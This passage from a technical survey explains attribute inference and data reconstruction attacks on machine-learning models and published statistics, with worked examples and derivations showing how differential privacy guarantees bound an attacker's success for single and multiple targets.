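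Jayaraman and Evans tried to remedy this by deleting those 39 records and retraining the model. About 23 of the 39 patients were still exposed, even though the new model had never seen their records, and about 11 others became newly exposed. This is strong evidence that the attack exploited what the model had learned about Hispanic patients in general.

### Why training with differential privacy did not help

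Jayaraman and Evans also trained the models with DP, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The hospital model's accuracy on new patients fell from 46% to 30%, but the attack hardly changed. An attacker with 50 records of their own, using the neurons alone, had a precision of 0.46, compared with 0.47 without DP. On the census data, the attack improved slightly with DP, and the average correlation between race and the neurons that tracked it rose from 0.29 to 0.38.

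This doesn't contradict the proof that DP limits Yeom and colleagues' advantage. On the private hospital model, the neuron attack had a precision of 0.49 for patients in the training data and 0.48 for patients outside it. DP keeps this difference small but doesn't limit the attack's gain over imputation, which was 0.22 when the attacker had only 50 records.

For example, suppose a large clinic has 1,000 older smokers, a number that is public, and 900 of them have code 7. The clinic publishes the 900 with enough noise for pure DP at ε = 1 under the replace-one relation, which changes the count by only about one patient on average. An attacker who had considered all ten codes equally likely now knows there is about a 90% chance that an older smoker at this clinic has code 7. DP guarantees Ines only that the count would have been almost the same without her.

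Salem and colleagues prove that a mechanism can prevent an attacker from telling neighbouring datasets apart and still reveal properties of the population they were drawn from. Hiding a population pattern would require a different privacy unit or a different kind of protection, and would often defeat the purpose of training the model.

### Is it a privacy violation to learn from population patterns?

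Researchers disagree about whether such an inference should count against the model. Jayaraman and Evans cite Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, for the view that the inference is simply science. One argument for this view is that Ines could not have prevented the inference by withholding her record. If it violated her privacy, so would any medical study that linked smoking to her illness, even one completed before she visited the clinic.

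Graham Cormode had taken the opposite position in 2011. As Jayaraman and Evans summarise it, a model poses a privacy risk if it allows a more accurate inference about an individual, whether or not that individual was in the training data. If an insurer turns Ines down because of her inferred diagnosis, she suffers the same harm whether or not the model was trained on her data.

Jayaraman and Evans take a position between the two. If the pattern is already public, an attacker can use imputation, and releasing the model adds no risk. If it isn't public, the model may be the only reason the attacker can make the inference, which they consider a legitimate cause for alarm. They also point out that people can prevent leaks about their own records by withholding those records, but the only defences against inference from population patterns are to restrict access to the model or limit what it discloses.

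Much of the dispute can be resolved by specifying whose decision the measurement should inform. Someone deciding whether to contribute a record needs to know how much worse off contributing would leave them, which Yeom and colleagues' main definition estimates. Reconstruction advantage (RAD) serves a similar purpose by comparing an attacker's success when the target's record was used with their success when another record replaced it. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what attackers could do with it that they cannot already do, so attacks on the model should be compared with imputation from the data a plausible attacker would have. The same comparison applies to published statistics and synthetic data. Experiments cannot settle the remaining dispute, which is whether a developer owes anything to people who never contributed data.

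### Why membership attacks rarely give the exact attribute

If a membership test could reliably recognise training records, an attacker could also use it to infer a missing attribute by testing each way of completing Ines's row, since only one completed version was in the data. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, found that this method fails for classifiers, even ones highly vulnerable to membership inference.

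Membership tests usually involve an easy comparison, such as telling Ines's row from Omar's when almost everything about them differs. Finding Ines's diagnosis requires telling her real row from nine others that differ only in the diagnosis code, and a classifier usually gives nearly the same output for all ten. Zhao and colleagues call the ability to make this finer distinction strong membership inference. They prove that an attribute attack can have a real advantage, by Yeom and colleagues' main definition, only if strong membership inference is possible. The proof assumes that the alternative records are about as plausible in the population as the real one.

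One study tested five membership attacks, two of them white-box, and measured how often each ranked a training record above a record outside the training data. When the two records differed in only a few attributes, the attacks did so close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from chance. On a dataset of people's location check-ins, one attack did not reach 70% until about ten of the 467 yes-or-no attributes differed.

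To test attribute inference, Zhao and colleagues hid the 15 most informative attributes of each check-in or purchase record, which left 32,768 ways to complete it. For image data, they hid five numerical features. The advantage in recovering every hidden value exactly never exceeded 0.007. They then counted a guess as correct if it got at least 8 of the 15 attributes right, which random guessing achieves half the time. By this looser standard, the advantage reached 0.16 on the check-in data. Overfitting increased this advantage. On the purchase data, it rose from 0.026 to 0.118 as they cut the data from 200,000 records to 20,000, while the advantage for exact recovery stayed below 0.006.

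*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) had already tested both kinds of attack on models trained with DP, and Zhao and colleagues note that attribute inference had the lower advantage there too. The warfarin model is different because it predicts a number. An attacker learns more from a patient's exact dose than from a class label, and each version of the gene shifts the prediction by a measurable amount.

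The "infeasibility" in the title is limited in two ways. Zhao and colleagues showed that strong membership inference failed for the attacks they tried, but a better attack might succeed. They also assume that the attacker already knows the population, so their near-zero advantage is compatible with the inferences that Jayaraman and Evans demonstrated. They acknowledge that correlations can be a privacy problem when the attacker doesn't know the population, but they don't study that case.

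### People who use a model

The target of an inference may also be someone who only uses a finished model. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a health app that recommends insulin to a user. Someone who sees the recommendation on a shared screen, and knows the user's age, sex and height, can work out which body weights would have led to it. Language models raise a related concern when they infer personal facts from what someone writes.

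Differentially private training is not designed to limit this leak, because the user's details were never in the training data. Comparing members with non-members doesn't measure the leak either. Its size depends on how far the answer narrows down the hidden attribute.

Jin and colleagues measured this with a model that uses insurance and health data to label people as high-risk. Their attacker knows everything about a person except their age, sees the label "high-risk", and queries the model to find the youngest age at which this person would still get that label. In the median case, the label was compatible with ages from 36.5 to 60, a range of 23.5 years. The experiment capped the range at 60, although older people would get the same label, so the attacker's real uncertainty was greater.

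As a defence, they had the service add random noise to 5,000 copies of each query and return the most common answer. Small changes in a person's details then rarely change the result, and a statistical test certifies how large a change can be without altering it. With the strongest noise they tried, the median range grew to about 30 years, but the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84%. With more moderate noise, the range was 27.7 years and accuracy was 93%. Hiding a few more years of a person's age therefore made the model noticeably less accurate in this experiment. Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid, because a recommendation that depends on a person's details will always reveal something about them.

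## How does differential privacy limit what an attacker can recover?

An attack can only beat the baseline κ if the release depends on the target record, and differential privacy (DP) limits that dependence. Suppose the clinic had trained its model with a stand-in record in place of Ines's. The attacker's guess would then have nothing to do with her, and it would match her record with probability at most κ. Under pure DP with the replace-one relation, putting her real record back raises the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor e^ε. That includes the set of outputs that lead the attacker to a correct guess, so

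γ ≤ κe^ε.

Balle and colleagues showed that, for any prior and any error function, the attacker's chance of success is at most κe^ε, where κ is the best chance of success without seeing the model. With ten equally likely diagnosis codes, κ is 0.1, so at ε = 1 the attacker has at most a 27.2% chance of recovering the right code. In this example, the bound exceeds 1 once ε passes about 2.3 and no longer limits the attacker.

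Most later bounds keep this argument but replace the factor e^ε with a more exact description of how the mechanism behaves on neighbouring datasets.

### Rényi and zero-concentrated DP

Mechanisms that add normal noise don't satisfy pure DP for any ε, because a rare, extreme output can favour one record over another by an arbitrarily large factor. Rényi DP limits an average of these factors instead of the largest one. A mechanism satisfies (t, ε)-Rényi DP, for an order t above 1, if for all neighbouring datasets D and D′

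E[(Pr[M(D) = θ] / Pr[M(D′) = θ])^t] ≤ e^((t−1)ε),

where the average is over outputs θ of M(D′). Higher orders give more weight to large ratios, and as t goes to infinity the condition becomes pure DP. Balle and colleagues proved that, under the replace-one relation,

γ ≤ (κe^ε)^((t−1)/t).

The proof weights each output that the stand-in record could have produced by how much more likely the real target makes it. Hölder's inequality then bounds the attacker's success by the product of two factors. One depends only on κ, and the other depends only on the weights, which Rényi DP limits.

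Zero-concentrated DP, with parameter ρ, is Rényi DP at every order at once, with ε = tρ at order t. Adding normal noise that gives μ-Gaussian DP also gives ρ = μ²/2. Since every order yields a valid bound, one can choose the order that yields the lowest, which is t = √(log(1/κ)/ρ). The result is

γ ≤ exp(−(√log(1/κ) − √ρ)²), as long as ρ < log(1/κ).

For μ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the best order is about 2.1 and the bound is 0.52.

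### Bounds from the output distributions

This bound is looser than it needs to be, because Rényi DP reduces the two output distributions to averages. Hayes and colleagues worked with the distributions themselves. They compared Q, the distribution of outputs when the mechanism runs on the known records alone, with P, the distribution when the target is added. An attack that ignores the target's influence succeeds on a set of outputs with probability at most κ under Q. Its real success is therefore at most

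B_κ(P, Q) = sup{P(E) : Q(E) ≤ κ},

which is the highest true positive rate that a membership test can reach with a false positive rate of κ.

For DP-SGD, P and Q have a simple worst case. The attacker sees every noisy gradient of the run and subtracts the contributions of all the known records. At each step this leaves noise, plus the target's clipped gradient if the target was in the batch. The attacker therefore has T numbers, one per step, each with noise of standard deviation σ in units of the clipping threshold. In the same units, each number is centred on 1 if the target was in that step's batch and on 0 if not.

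If every step uses the whole dataset, the target shifts all T numbers, and telling P from Q is the test for Gaussian DP with μ = √T/σ. For example, 100 steps with σ = 10 give μ = 1. If the batches are random, the attacker doesn't know which steps included the target, and there is no simple formula. Hayes and colleagues estimate the bound by simulation:

1. Draw N samples from Q.
2. For each sample, calculate how many times likelier it is under P than under Q.
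3. Keep the κN samples with the highest ratios.
4. Add up their ratios and divide by N.

A million samples are enough to keep the error of the final averaging step below 0.01 with 99.9% probability. The method fails when the baseline κ is small, because it keeps only a fraction κ of the samples. If κ is one in ten million, that fraction of a million samples is 0.1, which is less than one sample.

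Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, removed the need for simulation. They observed that B_κ is one minus the trade-off function at κ, so a mechanism with f-DP satisfies γ ≤ 1 − f(κ). For normal noise this gives

γ ≤ 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − κ) − μ),

and over several releases the μ values combine as √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …). For Laplace noise, another common choice, the bound equals κe^ε when κ is below e^(−ε)/2. For κ between that value and a half it is 1 − e^(−ε)/(4κ), which at κ = 0.1 and ε = 4 is 0.954.

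For DP-SGD with random batches, Kaissis and colleagues approximate the trade-off function with a series that takes about 1.5 seconds to compute, even for training runs on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs. After enough steps, the curve approaches that of Gaussian DP with

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where q is the chance that a given record is in a batch. With q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and σ = 1, μ is about 1.31, and an attacker with ten equally likely candidates succeeds at most 51% of the time. These approximations can fall slightly below the true bound, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to check them.

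Developers usually report ε at a single δ. This pair gives the bound γ ≤ κe^ε + δ, which is much weaker than the bound from the full privacy curve. For example, Gaussian DP with μ = 1 corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. When κ = 0.1, the bound from this pair exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing, while the full curve limits the attacker's probability of success to 39%.

Two training runs with the same (ε, δ) pair can differ in how well they resist reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues compared runs of 100 steps, all with ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, against an attacker with ten candidates. The bound on the attacker's success was about 0.20 when each batch included 1% of the records and about 0.35 when it included 99%. Kaissis and colleagues explain that the trade-off curves of such runs meet only at the point that the (ε, δ) pair describes. After 10,000 steps, the curves they compared were indistinguishable,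 and so were the bounds.

### One bound for three kinds of attack

Kulynych and colleagues proved that 1 − f(κ) also limits attribute inference and singling out. In a singling-out attack, the attacker writes a description that fits none of the known records, such as "a smoker over 60 from the North district". The attack succeeds if the description fits the target. The baseline is the highest probability that an allowed description fits a record drawn from the prior. The theorem holds under either neighbour relation, provided f describes the mechanism under the same relation.

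The proof rests on another way to write f-DP. A mechanism satisfies f-DP exactly when, for every set of outputs E and all neighbouring D and D′,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ 1 − f(Pr[M(D′) ∈ E]).

For a possible target z, let E be the set of outputs for which the attack would succeed against z. Let a(z) be the probability of E when z is in the data, and let b(z) be its probability when a fixed stand-in replaces z or, under add-or-remove, when z is missing. Then a(z) ≤ 1 − f(b(z)).

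The attacker's overall success rate is the average of a(z) over the prior, which is at most the average of 1 − f(b(z)). Because f is convex, this is at most 1 − f evaluated at the average of b(z). The average of b(z) is the success rate of a guess made without the target's record, so it is at most κ. Since 1 − f rises with its argument, the attacker's success rate is at most 1 − f(κ).

The convexity step means an attacker can't beat the bound by concentrating on some of the targets. Suppose a mechanism satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = 1, there are ten equally likely codes, and the attacker only ever guesses five of them, each with probability b = 0.2 when the target's record is missing. The attacker can then succeed up to 56.3% of the time on those five codes but always fails on the other five. The average success rate is therefore at most 28.1%, well below the bound of 38.9%.

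The stand-in can be any record, and a well-chosen one gives a tighter bound when the attacker knows roughly what the target looks like. Margaryan and Gupta use this for priors confined to a ball around a known point. For example, the five-patient clinic adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 years to its mean age, which gives μ = 1. If the attacker knows that Ines is between 50 and 70 and considers all 21 ages equally likely, the bound on the probability of an exact guess is 25% with μ = 1. If the stand-in is a 60-year-old, replacing it with anyone in that range moves the mean by at most two years, so the bound for this attacker can use μ = 0.1. It falls to 5.8%, against a baseline of 4.8%.

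### A sharper bound from Bayes' rule

For pure DP under the replace-one relation, Bayes' rule gives a lower limit than any of these. Suppose that after seeing the output θ, the attacker makes a guess that had a probability p of being right under the prior. The prior odds in its favour are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio

Pr[θ | the guess is right] / Pr[θ | the guess is wrong].

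Both probabilities are averages over possible target records, and changing one record for another changes the probability of θ by at most a factor e^ε. The ratio is therefore at most e^ε, and the odds after seeing the output are at most e^ε · p/(1 − p). Converted back into a probability, this is

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

The expression increases with p, and p is at most κ, so replacing p with κ gives an upper bound on γ. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* proves this bound as a special case of a result about many targets. Balle and colleagues cite an older bound for exact reconstruction from a finite list of candidates, and the two bounds are the same when all candidates are equally likely.

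Randomised response reaches this bound. With m equally likely values, 1/κ = m, so the bound is e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + m). Randomised response reports the true value with this same probability, so an attacker who believes the report succeeds as often as any attacker could. A tighter bound for pure DP therefore requires more information about the mechanism.

The argument applies to each output separately, so it also limits the attacker's success after the most revealing output. For a skewed prior, that success rate can be much higher than the average over all outputs. When 55% of patients have code 2 and ε = 1, the bound is 77%, which the attacker reaches only when the report is 2. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* shows that randomised response reaches the bound for every report if no value is more than e^ε times as likely as another under the prior.

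### The bounds compared

The table compares these bounds under the replace-one relation.

| Guarantee | Baseline κ | Earlier bound on γ | Sharper bound on γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure DP, ε = 1 | 0.1 | 0.272, from κe^ε | 0.232, from Bayes' rule |
| Pure DP, ε = 4 | 0.1 | None, since κe^ε = 5.46 | 0.86, from Bayes' rule |
| Gaussian DP, μ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.52, from concentrated DP | 0.39, from 1 − f(κ) |
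| Gaussian DP, μ = 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0044, from concentrated DP | 0.0033, from 1 − f(κ) |

At ε = 4, the Bayes bound still rules out certainty, but an attacker can be right 86% of the time, which is nearly all the attacker needs. The last two rows describe the same mechanism against different attackers. An attacker with ten candidates may succeed more than a third of the time, while one with 10,000 candidates has at most a one in 300 chance.

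### Why a large ε can still prevent reconstruction

An output of a pure ε-DP mechanism can multiply the odds of one candidate over another by at most e^ε, or about 1.44ε bits of evidence. An attacker needs about log₂ m bits to have a 50% chance of picking the right one of m equally likely candidates.

At ε = 10, an output can provide up to 14.4 bits of information. Recovering a four-digit number plate requires 13.3 bits, and the Bayes bound allows an attacker to succeed up to 69% of the time. A random nine-digit number requires about 30 bits, and the same mechanism limits the attacker's chance of recovering it to about one in 45,000.

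Gaussian DP shows the same pattern. A mechanism with μ = 3 has an ε of about 17 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which most practitioners would consider very weak. An attacker may be able to tell two equally likely records apart 93% of the time. But the chance of recovering a four-digit plate number is at most 24%, and for a random nine-digit number it is at most 0.14%.

Balle and colleagues extended this reasoning to records made of many continuous numbers, such as images. For an attacker who knows only that the target is a d-dimensional vector of length at most 1, κ is η^d, so pure DP gives

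γ ≤ η^d · e^ε.

With η = 0.5, d = 100 and ε = 50, an attacker's chance of success is at most about four in a billion. The bound stops limiting the attacker only when ε reaches about 69. Because κ shrinks exponentially as d rises, the attacker's chance approaches zero in high dimensions if ε grows more slowly than d.

The result also holds if the attacker's prior is a normal distribution around a best guess, with a standard deviation of at least 2η/√d in each coordinate. Before the release, the best guess is then typically off by at least 2η, twice the largest error that counts as success. With this prior, κ is at most about e^(−0.32d). For d = 100 and ε = 20, the attacker succeeds less than once in 100,000 attempts. With either prior, the same conclusion holds for zero-concentrated DP when ρ grows more slowly than d.

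How well differential privacy prevents reconstruction depends on how many dimensions of the target the attacker doesn't already know. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) finds that protection under zero-concentrated DP breaks down abruptly when the privacy parameter ρ becomes comparable to the target's dimension d. If the attacker knows that the target lies in a particular s-dimensional subspace, protection breaks down when ρ is comparable to s. A photograph of a face has thousands of pixel values, but an attacker who knows what faces look like may need to learn far fewer numbers to reconstruct a recognisable version.

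### When the secret is easy to guess

A large ε provides almost no guarantee for a yes-or-no attribute, because the attacker needs at most one bit. If both answers are equally likely, the Bayes bound on the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1, 98% at ε = 4 and more than 99.99% at ε = 10. The size of the rest of the record makes no difference, because an attacker who wants only one person's smoking status doesn't have to reconstruct the other columns.

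Secrets with many possible values can also be easy to guess if people choose them predictably. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* calculates the ε at which an attacker can close at most 5% of the gap between a secret's prior probability and certainty, with δ = 10⁻⁵. An ε of 17.8 is low enough for a random nine-digit number, but the most popular nine-digit password requires an ε of 0.25 under a standard model of how unevenly people choose passwords.

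When there are only two candidates, a developer can improve on 1 − f(κ). Suppose that the answer is "yes" with probability p. An attacker with a false positive rate of α makes at least

(1 − p)α + p·f(α)

errors on average, and the best attacker chooses the α that minimises this. Kulynych and colleagues prove that one minus this minimum limits the attacker's success under the replace-one relation.

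For Gaussian DP with μ = 1 and equally likely answers, the two-candidate bound limits the attacker's accuracy to 69%, compared with 84% from the general bound. The difference matters more for a rare condition. If 10% of patients have it, an attacker can be right 90% of the time by always guessing "no". The two-candidate bound allows only 90.1%, so the attacker gains almost nothing on average, whereas the general bound allows 98.9%, which would look like a serious leak.

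### A limit that does not depend on the baseline

All of these bounds require an estimate of κ. A developer who is releasing a model to the public may not know what every attacker already knows, and choosing a κ that is too low makes the bound on the attacker's success too low as well. Kulynych and colleagues therefore also give a limit on the attacker's gain over the baseline that holds for every κ:

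success − κ ≤ max over α of (1 − f(α) − α).

The right-hand side is the largest possible gap between the true and false positive rates of a membership test. It is also the total variation distance, the most by which the probability of any set of outputs can differ between two neighbouring datasets. For (ε, δ)-DP, it is at most Salem and colleagues' cap on membership advantage, which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and δ = 0. For Gaussian DP, it is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, or 0.38 at μ = 1. The limit holds under either neighbour relation, and standard privacy software can calculate it as the value of δ at ε = 0.

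Because this limit doesn't depend on κ, it can be very loose for a particular attacker. At μ = 1, the bound 1 − f(κ) allows a gain of 0.38 when κ is 0.31, but only 0.29 when κ is 0.1 and 0.003 when κ is one in 10,000. An attacker who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points.

The large clinic's noisy count raised an attacker's chance of guessing Ines's code from 10% to about 90%, a gain of 0.8. This may seem to contradict the limit, which is 0.46 for the ε = 1 used in that release.

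The limit applies to the informed adversary, who knows everyone else's row and so already knows that about 90% of the clinic's older smokers have code 7. For this attacker κ is about 0.9, and the release can add very little. The less-informed attacker learned the pattern from other people's records, and the bounds do not cover that kind of learning. If a developer calculates κ for an attacker who knows nothing about the population and then applies any of the formulas above, the resulting guarantee will not hold.

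### Can an attacker reach the unified bound?

Kulynych and colleagues conjectured that some non-trivial attack reaches the bound 1 − f(κ) exactly, which would mean that nobody can improve it without further assumptions. Whether the conjecture is true depends on the neighbour relation.

For pure DP under replace-one, the Bayes bound is lower than the unified bound for every κ strictly between 0 and 1, so no attack reaches the unified bound. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* also improves on the unified bound for Gaussian DP under replace-one. For each possible ε, its method finds the smallest δ for which the mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP. It then assumes that the attacker succeeds outright with probability δ and applies the Bayes bound otherwise. The developer can choose the ε that gives the lowest total. For μ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the best ε is close to 0.95, and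 the limit falls from 0.39 to 0.33.

Under add-or-remove, a variant of randomised response reaches the unified bound. Suppose the clinic publishes one code for each registered patient. If a patient has no diagnosis on file, it publishes one of the ten codes uniformly at random. If a patient has a diagnosis, it publishes the true code with probability e/10, about 0.272, and each of the others with probability about 0.081. Adding or removing a diagnosis changes the probability of any code by at most a factor of e, so the mechanism satisfies pure DP with ε = 1. If an attacker initially considers all ten codes equally likely and guesses the published one, the guess is right with probability e/10, which is exactly 1 − f(0.1).

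The same mechanism has an ε of about 1.21 under replace-one, and the Bayes bound for that ε is also 27.2%. The two bounds therefore match for this mechanism when each uses the ε for its own neighboring relation.

### From reconstruction robustness back to differential privacy

A mechanism can resist reconstruction for one prior without satisfying differential privacy. Kaissis and colleagues point out that reconstruction robustness limits the attacker's true positive rate only at a false positive rate of κ, while f-DP limits it at every false positive rate.

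Robustness does imply DP if it holds for every pair of records z and z′ in which z′ is initially e^ε times as likely as z. Balle and colleagues' theorem also covers mechanisms that let an attacker do slightly better than always guessing z′. If no attack on any such pair names the exact record with probability above γ, the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP under the replace-one relation with

δ = max{0, (e^ε + 1)γ − e^ε}.

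To prove this, they take any set of outputs E and consider an attacker who guesses z when the output is in E and z′ otherwise. This attacker succeeds with probability

(Pr[M(D₋ ∪ {z}) ∈ E] + e^ε(1 − Pr[M(D₋ ∪ {z′}) ∈ E])) / (e^ε + 1),

which by assumption is at most γ. Rearranging gives the definition of (ε, δ)-DP.

The requirement on γ is strict. At ε = 1, always guessing the likelier record succeeds 73.1% of the time, and δ is zero if no attack does better. If attacks can succeed 74% of the time, the theorem guarantees only δ = 0.033. That is far too large for most uses, because a mechanism that published one record in thirty in full could satisfy it.

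## What changes when the attacker targets many people or knows less?

Most of the bounds so far concern an attacker who wants one record and knows all the others, but real attackers often want many records and know few. For example, someone who tries to reconstruct a census from its published tables starts without knowing anyone's answers and tries to recover as many as possible.

*Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) examines synthetic data that Israel's Ministry of Health released in February 2024, based on about 166,000 births, with a differential privacy (DP) guarantee of ε = 9.98. Possible attackers differ in what they know and want. A health organisation holds the full records of its own members and might want everyone else's. A chain of baby shops can work out a baby's sex and birth date from purchases, and might want to know how many children the mother has had. A curious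 neighbour or a journalist has nobody's record. The release's designers chose ε by rules of thumb, such as staying within the range of earlier releases, so the figure doesn't indicate how well any of these attackers would do.

### A game with many targets

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* covers many such attackers with one game.

1. Draw n target records independently, each from its own prior.
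2. Run the mechanism on them, together with any other records. The attacker knows these other records and may even have chosen them.
3. Give the attacker the output, the priors and a description of the mechanism. The attacker makes k guesses.
4. Count the targets that the guesses hit.

A hit on a person can mean that the guess for that person matches their record exactly, or that any of the k guesses comes within η of it. As with a single target, the choice of priors determines whether the attack is membership inference, attribute inference or reconstruction.

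Suppose the attacker has seen an output θ and made their guesses. Let pᵢ be the probability that these guesses would hit a fresh record drawn from target i's prior. If the mechanism satisfies pure ε-DP under the replace-one relation, then for every output θ and every number v,

Pr[at least v hits | θ] ≤ Pr[S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ ≥ v].

Here the Sᵢ are independent coin flips, and Sᵢ is 1 with probability

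βᵢ = e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/pᵢ)

and 0 otherwise. This is the single-target bound from Bayes' rule, with pᵢ in place of κ. At ε = 0 it equals pᵢ, so the release gives the attacker nothing.

The proof reveals the targets one at a time. Bayes' rule limits the chance of hitting target i to βᵢ, whatever the earlier records turn out to be. The hits may depend on each other, but because these limits always hold, the number of hits is no more likely to reach any given total than if each hit were an independent coin flip with probability βᵢ.

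Suppose the clinic releases noisy statistics about 100 patients with ε = 1, and the attacker guesses each patient's diagnosis from ten equally likely codes. Without the release, the attacker gets 10 right on average and has a 4% chance of getting 16 or more. With the release, each coin in the theorem lands heads with probability 0.232, so the attacker gets at most 23.2 right on average and has at most a 4.5% chance of getting 31 or more. An attack that got 40 right would be strong evidence that the mechanism did not satisfy ε = 1, because the theorem limits the chance of 40 or more to about 1 in 7,500.

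Randomised response reaches this bound, as it does for a single target. If it randomises each patient's code separately, the number of hits follows exactly the coin-flip distribution.

Some targets can also be easier to guess than others. If the attacker could already guess the codes of 50 of the 100 patients with probability 0.5 each, those patients' coins would each have a probability of 0.731. The attacker would then average 30 hits without the release and at most about 48 with it.

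### When the guarantee includes a δ

For a mechanism with f-DP, the developer can choose any ε above 0 and calculate the smallest δ for which f guarantees (ε, δ)-DP:

δ_f(ε) = max over α of (1 − f(α) − e^ε α).

On average over outputs, the attacker's count then satisfies

Pr[at least v hits] ≤ Pr[S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ ≥ v] + n · δ_f(ε).

The added term grows with the number of targets because each target's row could, with small probability, leak in full. For example, a mechanism that publishes each row independently with probability δ satisfies (0, δ)-DP. It exposes at least one of n people with probability about nδ when nδ is small.

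With strong noise, the added term is negligible. Gaussian DP with μ = 0.25 has a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 1, which adds 0.0003 to the probabilities in the 100-patient example. With μ = 1, δ is 0.127 at ε = 1, so the added term is 12.7 and the bound is useless. Raising ε to 3.8 lowers the term to 0.01, but raises each coin's probability to 0.83.

The average number of correct guesses is easier to limit. For μ = 1 and ten equally likely codes, the best single-target limit was 0.33. That limit applies to each patient, so the attacker guesses at most 33 of the 100 codes correctly on average. This only weakly limits how often an attacker might get far more than 33 right.

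### A baseline for the guess the attacker makes

The probability pᵢ is that of the guess the attacker actually makes, whereas κ in reconstruction robustness (ReRo) is that of the best guess in advance. The two can differ greatly when the prior is skewed.

Suppose again that 55% of patients have code 2 and 5% have each of the other nine codes. After seeing a release with ε = 1, an attacker guesses code 7 for 100 patients and is right for 50 of them. A guess of code 7 has a prior probability of only 0.05, which gives a coin probability of 0.125. The attacker should therefore average at most 12.5 correct guesses, and the chance of 50 is practically zero. The single-target limit for κ = 0.55 is 77%, so comparing the attacker's 50% success rate with that limit would not reveal anything unusual.

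*Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Each picture in a dataset is the Mona Lisa with probability ½ and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen, and the attacker succeeds by reproducing any picture in the dataset. Guessing the Mona Lisa almost always works, so the baseline success rate is close to 1. An attacker who recovers a citizen's private photograph can't do noticeably better than that, so the definition doesn't count the recovery as a leak.

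Cohen and colleagues first tried counting only guesses that would be unlikely to match a fresh dataset. No threshold for "unlikely" suits every case. If the data are random bits and the attacker has to guess the value of one, every guess matches a fresh dataset half the time, so any threshold below ½ excludes every guess and makes every mechanism look safe.

They instead compare each attacker's success on the real dataset D with the success of the same guess on a fresh dataset T from the same distribution. A mechanism has Narcissus resiliency if, for every attacker,

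Pr[the guess matches D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[the same guess matches T] + δ.

The Mona Lisa matches both datasets, so guessing it gives the attacker no advantage. A citizen's photograph is likely to match only D.

The coin-flip bound uses the same idea and is tighter when secrets are easy to guess. If a guess has a prior probability of ½ and ε = 1, the inequality above with δ = 0 gives an upper limit of 1.36 on the success rate, which rules out nothing, while the coin's probability is 0.731.

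Attack-specific priors are harder to use for mechanisms with a δ, because the coins' probabilities then vary with the output and the developer has to estimate them by running the mechanism many times on fresh data. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* also gives a version that needs no such runs and has a smaller error term. This version calculates each coin's probability from the most guessable record, which brings back the weakness that the attack-specific prior was meant to remove. The paper's comparisons with real attacks use this version.

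### An attacker who knows only the population

Cummings and colleagues adapted ReRo to an attacker who knows how common each kind of record is but has no one's data. In their version, called distributional reconstruction robustness, all n records are drawn independently from the same distribution π. The attacker knows π, sees the mechanism's output and guesses a single record.

Because this attacker has no particular person in mind, the definition has to specify which record to compare the guess with. Using the closest record in the dataset measures the risk to the most exposed person, while using a random record measures the risk to an average person. For pure ε-DP under the replace-one relation, the attacker's success is at most nκe^ε against the closest record and κe^ε against a random one.

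The table applies these limits to a dataset of 100 patients, with 1,000 equally likely rows, exact matching and ε = 1.

| Record compared with the guess | Success without the release | Limit with the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The closest of the 100 | 9.5% | 27% |
| One picked at random | 0.1% | 0.27% |

The closest-record limit quickly becomes useless as the dataset grows. If ε = 9.98 is read as a replace-one guarantee, the limit for the Israeli birth data falls below 1 only if κ is under about 3 in 10 billion. The data have only six attributes, so the most common combination almost certainly has a higher probability than that. An attacker can also score well on this measure without seeing a release. If some row has probability 1/n, guessing it matches at least one of the n records about 63% of the time when n is large.

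The limit for a random record is κe^ε, the same as for the informed adversary. The neighbour therefore can't exceed the informed adversary's limit, but this doesn't show how much worse the neighbour does. Both limits also use the most guessable record as their baseline.

Distributional robustness is a weaker property than ReRo because it averages over datasets. Suppose every record is 20 random bits, and a mechanism publishes one record in full if all the others contain only zeros, and otherwise publishes nothing. Such a dataset almost never occurs, so the mechanism looks safe for an average person. But ReRo has to hold for every set of other records, including the all-zero set, so the mechanism fails it for every γ below 1.

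*Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) argues that assuming an informed attacker often makes releases less useful than they could be. But it points out that earlier definitions for weaker attackers have problems when the data are correlated.

### Why the records have to be independent

The multi-target proof assumes that learning some targets' records does not change the prior for the next target. This is not true of people who share a home, for example.

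Suppose Ines lives with three other patients, and an infection has reached either all four or none of them, with equal probability. The clinic publishes its number of infected patients with Laplace noise that gives pure DP at ε = 1 under the replace-one relation. The attacker knows the status of everyone outside the household.

If Ines lived alone, her infection would change the count by one, and the attacker could guess her status correctly 70% of the time. This is within the 73% that DP allows for a yes-or-no secret. In the shared household, the count changes by four and the attacker is right 93% of the time. Ines could not have prevented this by withholding her record, because the attacker would still have been right 89% of the time using the other three records.

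An informed adversary, who already knows the housemates' status, would learn nothing from this release.

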